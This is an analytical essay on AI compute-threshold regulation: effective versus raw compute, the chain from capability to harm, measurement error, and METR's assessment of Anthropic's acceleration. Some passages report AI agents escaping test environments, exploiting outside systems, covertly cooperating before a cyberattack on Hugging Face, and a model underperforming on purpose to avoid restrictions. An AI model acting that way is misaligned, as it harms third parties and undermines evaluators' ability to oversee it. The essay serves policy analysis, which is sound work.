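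This defence is convincing if people use the time the cap gives them for safety work, and if post-training does not speed up enough to cancel the delay. The authors do not claim to know whether the second condition holds, and Ivanov's data come from an industry without a cap. The risk that the cap crowds out better rules also deserves more weight than they give it. A company that had met its loss limit could claim to have slowed down while its models improved quickly through reinforcement learning.

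The group's preferred plan goes back to counting compute, but by purpose instead of by model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then move compute from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Moving the compute would slow reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it would also create an overhang, because a company could switch its chips back to capabilities research whenever the agreement ended.

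## Does adjusted compute predict harm better than raw compute?

FLOP, loss and benchmark scores matter to a regulator only as signs that a model might do damage. A rule based on compute therefore assumes a chain of four steps:

training compute → general capability → dangerous capability → harm

General capability is what broad benchmarks measure. A dangerous capability is the ability to do something specific and harmful, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Harm is any resulting damage to people, finances or infrastructure.

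Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe almost the same chain, with loss as an extra step between compute and capability. Each step correlates imperfectly with the next, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they still defend it as the best first filter available.

If each step in the chain from compute to harm depends only on the one before it, and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the correlations at each link. With invented correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for the three links, raw compute has a correlation of 0.22 with harm. A perfect efficiency multiplier would raise the first correlation to 1 and the total to 0.28. Raising the last correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the total more, to 0.34, but no compute multiplier can do that. A risk weight is meant to raise the middle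 correlation.

### From compute to general capability

Ryan Greenblatt tried to express the first link in human terms in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human ability within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of two million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd.

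He compared several cases:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and intelligence test scores | 2 to 6 |

The exam comparison is the easiest to check. Greenblatt converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4's lead averaged 1.2 standard deviations over five exams, ranging from 0.5 on the SAT, a test for college applicants, to 1.9 in calculus. He estimates that the models' effective compute differed by a factor of 10 to 30, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

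The brain comparison is much looser. It treats a brain 12% larger as a model with 12% more training compute, although a larger brain doesn't come with more experience to learn from. Greenblatt gives it little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat. He describes the error bars on the final figure as "huge" and the whole post as more speculative than his usual work.

Even so, the estimate helps to show how much a multiplier could matter. A multiplier of 4 is six tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, which makes it worth about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift a programmer from 2,700th place to about 200th. At 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the same multiplier would be worth 2.4 standard deviations, enough to lift the same programmer past everyone in the profession. So a regulator who knew the multiplier exactly would still have only a vague idea of its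 practical effect.

Ruan and colleagues' benchmark-based scale made more accurate predictions than raw FLOP, and a capability index ranks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 correctly, while raw compute does not. These results are better evidence than Greenblatt's figures, which don't show whether effective compute predicts capability better than raw compute does.

The size of the advantage depends on which models are being compared. Suppose multipliers are spread evenly over a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale and have nothing to do with how much compute a developer uses. The correlation between the logarithms of raw and effective compute then depends on how widely raw compute varies:

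| Largest raw compute relative to the smallest | Correlation with effective compute |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000× | 0.95 |
| 10× | 0.71 |
| 3× | 0.43 |

Raw compute is good enough to separate frontier models from small chatbots, but it is a poor way to rank the leading developers' models against each other. Most of the difficult decisions near a threshold are about those models.

### From general to dangerous capability

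In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test the second link, though for a different purpose. They suspected that many supposed safety benchmarks simply give higher scores to more capable models, which would let a company present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score from twelve general benchmarks, using the same kind of principal component analysis as Ruan and colleagues. One component accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores. They then measured how well the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They repeated this with training FLOP in place of the capability score for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

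Two of their tests measure how much people, or a model standing in for them, like a chatbot's answers:

| Test | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with raw training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, general capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The capability score is in effect an adjusted measure, yet it predicted these results no better than raw FLOP did. This is probably because Ren and colleagues included models from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, plus a larger mixture of experts, and almost any measure of size ranks models similarly over such a wide range. A high correlation over that range is therefore weak evidence for any particular measure, and the result leaves open whether adjustment is useful among frontier models.

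Neither test in the table measures danger. Ren and colleagues score every benchmark so that higher means safer, so a model scores higher on a test of hazardous knowledge when it knows less. If capability and hazard were closely linked, capability would have a strongly negative correlation with the safety score. There is good reason to expect this for hazardous knowledge, because an exam on dangerous pathogens resembles the medical and academic exams that make up part of the capability score, and a model that has learned one subject from its training text has usually learned the other.

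A model's ability to carry out an attack is harder to predict from an exam. A model can know what a software flaw is and still fail to exploit one, because an attack takes many steps, working tools and the ability to recover from mistakes. The result also depends on how much effort the testers put into getting the model to perform.

OpenAI's own risk assessments from 2025 allow a rough comparison of the two measures. In February, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI described this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Raw compute was probably lower for GPT-5, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order for biological risk too, while the capability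 index ranked them correctly.

That is one point in favour of adjustment, but OpenAI had rewritten its risk levels between the two releases, so the ratings are not on the same scale. OpenAI also did not give GPT-5 the high rating in cybersecurity. A single score for general capability could not have predicted both results without a separate cut-off for each field.

Anthropic's releases of May 2025 fit the chain better. The company applied stronger protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4, the larger and more expensive of two new models, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pattern at several developers, which added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The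 companies made these judgements under uncertainty, though, and a company that expects its best model to be the most dangerous may also test it hardest and treat it most cautiously.

By late 2026, some of the evidence came from outside tests. Ziosi reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. As a group, models became more capable and more dangerous over the same period. It is much less clear whether a general score can identify which of two similar models is more dangerous in a particular field. For example, the Claude models' unusual strength in coding matters more for cyberattacks than for biology.

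### Small biology models

General capability is least reliable as a predictor of harmful capability for specialised biology models. A program that predicts protein structures cannot hold a conversation or write code, so its general capability is close to zero, but it could still help an expert with a dangerous project.

Heim and Koessler distinguish narrow biological tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, from language models like ESM3 that are trained on a large amount of biological sequence data and have a variety of uses. They are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for either type, but they doubt it more for the narrow tools.

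Their first doubt is about scaling. A compute threshold works only if more compute reliably makes a model better at the thing regulators fear, and in 2024 researchers had not established scaling laws for narrow biological tools. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. A developer who replaces dangerous viruses in the training data with harmless bacteria uses as many FLOP as one who keeps them. Thresholds could make sense for language models trained on biological sequences, but the research on those was similarly sparse.

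The other doubt is that a threshold low enough to cover biological tools would also cover many universities and small companies, because these tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. If a general-purpose model takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a biological tool would take about 2 × 10²³, just above the 10²³ threshold in the revoked US executive order. As of July 2024, outside analysts had estimated that one model exceeded that threshold.

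An efficiency multiplier doesn't solve either problem. If compute is a poor guide to a tool's danger, compute multiplied by 4 is a poor guide too. A risk weight at least brings such models to a regulator's attention, but all models in the category get the same weight, whether they design antibodies or viral proteins. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act allow a more specific judgement, but only for general-purpose models. For narrow tools, it would make more sense to ask what data the developer used and what the tool can do than to count operations.

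### From dangerous capability to harm

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Two equally capable models would have the same adjusted compute even if one were released behind strong filters and the other as a free download. A US government centre found DeepSeek models far easier to hijack than American ones, which shows how large differences in safeguards can be.

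Heim and Koessler add three influences that lie outside the model. The first is the balance between attack and defence, since the same skill at finding flaws can help a criminal exploit them or a company repair them. The second is the number, ability and willingness of people who want to cause harm. The third is how well society copes, for instance through stable institutions and good emergency services.

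All three change over time, so even a perfect adjustment would not hold risk constant. Suppose a model with an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. If hospitals use similar models to find and repair those flaws over the next two years, a new model with the same effective compute would then be less dangerous. Heim and Koessler conclude that progress in training efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. If society adapts, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

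More capability can also reduce some kinds of harm. A more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick, but people rely on it for more important work, so each mistake can do more harm. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought nobody had the data to tell which effect was larger.

Researchers now have more incidents to study. California's recommendations of November 2026 followed what the governor called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. To learn about thresholds from these incidents, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each one, how much compute it took, how it scored on tests, and how many similar models ran without an incident, and for how long.

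The public cannot get most of this information. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, according to LegiScan. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report, but its figures will be anonymised and combined, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Readers will learn how many incidents there were but won't be able to match them to models. Confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed report could help other attackers. The state could still do the matching itself if developers also gave it their compute figures and test results. Ziosi describes generating more evidence about AI risks as a main purpose of the law, and this would be a cheap way to do it.

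Even if complete records showed that the companies with the most capable models report the most incidents, capability might be only part of the reason. These companies also run the most agents, give them the most access to computers and look hardest for problems. Dividing the number of incidents by the hours that agents ran would remove some of this distortion.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

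McCandlish says the 10²⁶ threshold did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

If McCandlish is right, a model below the raw threshold was involved in a serious incident, and the threshold failed in the way its critics had predicted. That alone doesn't show that an adjusted threshold would have done better. Suppose the model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A multiplier of just over 2 would have brought it within scope, but so would a raw threshold of 10²⁵. If it took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a raw threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed it too, and only a multiplier above 20 would have been enough. OpenAI keeps its training compute secret, so outsiders cannot tell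 which case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI had also not released the model and had underestimated it, so a multiplier based on test scores would have helped only if the company had tested the model properly before letting it act on its own. A multiplier based on pretraining loss would have missed anything the model learned through reinforcement learning.

Being within scope would not by itself have prevented the attack. In this incident, the compute threshold mainly affects whether a developer must report to the state afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence about what a regulator learns than about whether a different threshold would have reduced harm.

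### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Sara Hooker, the most prominent critic of compute thresholds, wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) while leading the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers in two claims, that compute does not determine capability and that capability does not determine risk.

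To support the first claim, Hooker lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. Comparing them by parameters (8 billion and 180 billion) instead of FLOP exaggerates the difference. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama therefore has a 22nd of Falcon's parameters but took about a fifth of the compute. Multiplying Llama's compute by more than about 5 would correct the ranking, so this part of Hooker's case supports adjusted compute as much as it counts against raw compute.

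The second claim applies to both raw and adjusted compute. Cohere points out that risk also depends on the training data, where people use the model and how much work the developer has done to make it safe. Thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, such as those for low birth weight and obstacles near airports, because clear evidence links the measurement to the harm. Nobody has shown that FLOP is linked to harm from AI models in this way, and applying an efficiency multiplier would not show it either.

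Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and base decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. They argue that a crude measure that is easy to apply is acceptable if the duties it triggers are also fairly easy to meet, such as notifying the government and running tests. They point to American environmental rules, where a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a fuller risk assessment, and to EU rules that require online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

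Hooker's side can fairly reply that later tests can correct a filter's false alarms, by showing that the model is harmless, but not its misses, because nobody tests a model that the filter let through. Cohere warns that models well below a threshold may become more capable than models above it and still get less oversight. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models with little compute could pose significant risks, but they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

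Cohere wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the current thresholds. That was plausible for the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Heim and Koessler counted one model officially reported above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by that month, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

Heim and Koessler's forecasts have not held up well. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all, and thought post-training was unlikely to let models skip several generations of scaling. They recommended counting only pretraining compute. The first reasoning model came out the same year, and o3 later scored well above GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining. Hooker warned that optimisation after pretraining would matter more and more, which was closer to what happened.

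Heim and Koessler are sceptical of adjusted compute, for reasons that still apply. They call it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but only as good as the performance measure behind it. Effective compute based on a biology test, for example, measures only capability in biology. They consider effective compute based on loss no better than training compute, which goes too far, since loss reflects a better training recipe and raw FLOP do not. But they are right that the name can mislead by suggesting a more complete measure, because a figure in "effective FLOP" sounds like a measure of danger even when the underlying test is unrelated to danger. They recommended leaving effective compute to companies' internal use until researchers agreed on a standard way to measure it.

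An adjusted threshold also tracks the cost of training less closely than a raw one. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million at 10²⁵. A raw threshold of 10²⁶ therefore exempts small companies almost automatically. With a multiplier of 10, a developer could reach an adjusted 10²⁶ for about $7 million. The regulator will want to know about a dangerous model whatever it cost to train, but the threshold will no longer protect small developers unless the rule also has a revenue test like SB 53's.

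### What a proper test would look like

To find out which measure is better, researchers would need a list of models with their raw compute, their adjusted compute and an independent judgement of which ones were dangerous. They would then count the dangerous models that each measure missed and the harmless models that it flagged. LawAI's comments on a draft report for California warned that a threshold could produce both errors at once, which it called "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result".

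Suppose a list has 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The results might look like this:

| Rule | Models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw compute, high threshold | 20 | 3 | 13 |
| Adjusted compute, threshold set to flag as many | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Raw compute, lower threshold | 40 | 1 | 31 |

The adjusted rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the high raw threshold. Whether it beats the lower raw threshold depends on how much damage a miss does. If a miss does 5 times as much damage as a false alarm, total damage, counting each false alarm as 1, is 22 under the adjusted rule and 36 under the lower threshold. If a miss does 20 times as much, the totals are 52 and 51, so the lower threshold does slightly better. A study that compared adjusted compute only with the existing threshold would leave out the lower raw threshold,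 which is the strongest alternative.

A fair comparison would need danger ratings from tests that are not used in the adjustment. If a capability index already included the cybersecurity test, it would predict that test's result partly because the result was one of its inputs. The multipliers would also have to be set before the danger tests are run, because a regulator has to decide without knowing the results. Testers would need to put equal effort into every model, including models far below the thresholds, which companies have little reason to examine closely.

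The small number of models is a harder limit. Only dangerous models that one rule catches and the other misses can show which rule misses fewer. If the two rules were equally good, each such model would be equally likely to favor either one. It would therefore take at least six such models, all favoring adjusted compute, to meet the usual statistical standard of a less than 5% chance of a result that lopsided in either direction. GPT-5 and the model in the Hugging Face incident might be two such cases, but neither has a published FLOP count. Models from the same developer also provide less evidence than independent cases because they share data and methods.

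Nobody appears to have published such a test. Ren and colleagues came close with their two sets of correlations, but they did not set thresholds or count errors. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models compute thresholds will cover by 2028, which helps estimate the burden on regulators but cannot show how many of those models would be harmless. The count is also uncertain, partly because the EU's rules may not apply to image and video generators or to models available only outside Europe.

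California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model could have tested whether the definition identifies the dangerous models, but the law doesn't require this. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the review must consider whether the definition still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Yet the legislature had already acknowledged in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk. A definition could therefore pass the review by covering all the most advanced models, even if it missed every dangerous model behind them.

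## Can multipliers be measured fairly across developers, and can they be gamed?

The leading developers keep their FLOP counts secret, along with most of what determines a multiplier, including the training data, the details of the recipe and the models that only their own staff use. Anthropic introduces its proposed metrics by admitting that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A regulator who wants to compare developers has to estimate multipliers from outside or send someone to inspect the lab, and the quality of the result will vary by developer.

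### Estimating compute from outside

Models with downloadable weights are the easiest cases. Anyone can count the parameters, and the developer often discloses the number of training tokens, so 6ND gives a good estimate. For a closed model, analysts usually start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 series took the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If they ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold. Nesov's earlier guess of 50,000 chips would give 1.6 × 10²⁶, above it.

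Analysts can also estimate compute from cost. Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $20 million would buy 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million would buy 7.1 × 10²⁵.

A third method estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models with similar scores used. It can't be used to calculate a multiplier, because it assumes that the model is about as efficient as the others.

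Errors in the hardware method multiply. If analysts know the number of chips, the utilisation and the running time each to within a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 2. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic for a run that used 8-bit arithmetic could make the estimate wrong by another factor of 2.

The multiplier has an error of its own. For two independent errors of a and b, expressed as factors, the error of the product is

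combined factor = e^√((ln a)² + (ln b)²)

Suppose compute is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the multiplier by a factor of 3. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.69 and 1.10, their squares add up to 1.69, and the square root of that sum is 1.30. The combined uncertainty is therefore a factor of e^1.30, or about 3.7, so a central estimate of 10²⁵ effective FLOP has a range from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁵. The other rows in the table show the effect of better information.

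| Error in raw compute | Error in multiplier | Error in product | Range around 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| factor of 2 | factor of 3 | factor of 3.7 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| none | factor of 3 | factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| factor of 2 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.2 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| none | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Forcing developers to disclose their FLOP counts would have limited benefit, because the multiplier is a larger source of error than compute. Reducing the multiplier's error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 improves the estimate of capability-adjusted compute more than eliminating the error in compute.

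The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but often they aren't. An evaluator might estimate effective compute from test scores, then divide it by an estimate of raw compute to get the multiplier. If the raw compute estimate is double the true value, the multiplier will be half what it should be. These errors cancel when the two are multiplied, so the adjusted figure is only as uncertain as the scores. The multiplier is still unreliable, which matters when comparing developers' efficiency.

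Comparing two developers is harder than rating one. If each adjusted figure has an independent error of a factor of 3.7, the ratio between them has an error of a factor of about 6.3. The evaluator could be confident that one model was ahead only if its figure were more than six times the other's. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel, which is a strong reason to give both the same tests.

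### Why equally good models get unequal scores

Developers mostly run different tests on their models, and rivals can't run the internal tests that Anthropic's AECI uses. A company may also tune its models, deliberately or not, to the kinds of problems its own staff thought to test.

Loss figures have a simpler version of this problem. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that a model that reads text byte by byte will have a very different loss from one with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even if both are equally capable. Evaluators can fix this by dividing every model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text. If the 300 tokens of code in the earlier tokenizer example take up 1,000 bytes, a loss of 0.91 per token equals 0.273 per byte. No similar calculation can correct for a difference in the test text, like that between OpenAI's code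 and Anthropic's.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Suppose it raises a model's score on one benchmark from 50% to 60%. That increase corresponds to about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if the benchmark is ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with capability, and about 5 points if it is WeirdML, where they rise more gradually. Each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 9 points, so an evaluator who relied on that benchmark alone would overstate effective compute by a factor of 1.6 with ARC-AGI or 3.7 with WeirdML. The effect is smaller in an index of 41 benchmarks, unless many of them have leaked. In a regulatory test, contamination harms the careless developer by making its model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who carefully removes test questions gets a lower multiplier.

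Prompting, tools and spending can affect the result even more. Davidson and colleagues found that giving a model tools or letting it revise its work produced gains equivalent to 10 or 20 times the training compute. A company that tests its model as a plain chatbot could therefore report a tenth of the effective compute that a more thorough tester would find. Models also need to be tested with equal budgets, since the ranking of two models can reverse when both get more tokens.

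Even the human baseline for a test can vary. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR takes the average time of successful human attempts and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

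Errors that leave a growth rate accurate can still make a multiplier unreliable, because a multiplier is a level. If all models take the same tasks and METR compares them with the same people, the errors shift every model's result and do little harm. They do more harm when each company recruits its own people and sets its own tasks. Epoch AI's index is better suited to comparing developers because one organisation rates them all on one scale. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a Bayesian version that allows direct comparisons between models.

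Outside testers also mostly see only what companies release. The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, for example, uses public models.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

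*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account of the data it received from Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. These are almost exactly the inputs a multiplier requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it could check Anthropic's records but not whether a different tester would have got higher scores from the same models.

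Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The published part of the evidence is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

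METR also got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the second is right, a regulator using a shared index would give Anthropic too low a multiplier.

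Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions covered most of METR's key evidence and included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the closest thing in the report to a measured compute multiplier. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

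That concern is reasonable, and it applies to any regulator who would publish multipliers. Publishing a number such as 4 discloses little, but publishing the evidence for it would disclose which methods work. Without the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator, and METR said readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The arrangement had other weak points. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR pointed out that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. A regulator with legal powers would not need an invitation, though it would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

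Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report did make one clear difference. In the public version in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

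The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so no one could say with confidence whether the company was above or below 2. A legal threshold for a compute multiplier would lead to the same kind of dispute, with more money at stake.

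### What the acceleration would mean for multipliers

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, the compute multiplier must have grown more than twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

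On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and the multiplier, c and m. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, the multiplier's new rate, m′, must satisfy

c + m′ = 2(c + m), so m′/m = 2 + c/m

The multiplier now grows 2.5 times as fast as it used to if compute previously contributed half as much growth as the multiplier, and 3 times as fast if they contributed equally. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times.

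By rough industry figures, if raw compute grew 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute grew 30× a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 900× a year, so if compute still grew 5×, efficiency would have to grow 180×. The multiplier of a company's best recipe would then rise by a factor of 3.7 in three months, which is as large as the measurement error in the earlier example. These inputs are not Anthropic's own, and a benchmark index may not translate neatly into compute. But if anything like this is happening, an annual audit would be badly out of date for most of the year.

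### The dispute over the trend lines

METR fitted one line to AECI scores from before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it. Readers soon fitted other lines to the same scores. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain, because their scores continue the steep climb. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

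dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well, and starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gives 1.69. Using only the smaller Opus models gives a slope of almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them cannot continue. A possible reason is that Anthropic now trains Opus models partly on the outputs of Mythos, which lets them catch up for a while.

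dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. dprkay also allows that the pattern could be noise, given the very large error bars. The choice of which models to include moves the answer about as much as the question of whether acceleration is modest or dramatic, and the published scores can't settle it.

Others accept the steeper line but dispute its cause. nostalgebraist suspects a delayed boost from reinforcement learning, and adds that if there were two separate causes, the industry's frontier would probably have sped up twice, which it has not. The cause matters under Anthropic's policy, where the question is whether AI is behind the acceleration. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The cause doesn't matter for a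 compute multiplier, since a more efficient recipe counts the same whoever discovered it.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) looked for the same acceleration at OpenAI. If AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it should have helped OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are not far behind. In OpenAI's own data, researchers used about ten times as many tokens as in July and changed far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. But the number of experiments is a weak test, because better-chosen experiments would also speed up progress, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall much faster in 2026.

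Staff impressions don't help much either. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra calculates that researchers' labour must become about 10 times as productive to double overall progress, because new ideas also need compute for experiments and get harder to find. She finds the staff average surprisingly close to her figure, but both numbers are too uncertain for their agreement to mean much.

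METR's estimate of "about twice" is the best available, mainly because METR saw evidence that its critics did not. Readers who rely only on the published scores have less reason to choose 2 over 1.5. METR also did not publish a multiplier for any single model. Estimating one company's rate of improvement took about 27 weeks of full-time work, and a regulator would have the harder task of measuring a level for each model that can be compared fairly with other companies' models.

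### How a developer could lower its figure

The errors discussed so far are unintentional. A rule that attached burdensome duties to a high multiplier would also give developers a reason to produce a low one. Different ways of doing this distort different things, so no single check catches them all.

A developer could deliberately lower a model's test scores, for instance by using weak prompts, withholding tools or stopping early. A model might also do badly on purpose if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. At 9 index points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a score only 3 points too low cuts the estimate by more than half. An outside team can check for this through independent elicitation, using its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get the best performance it can. The team needs access to the version that staff or customers use. METR's assessment of Anthropic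 did not include this check for unreleased models.

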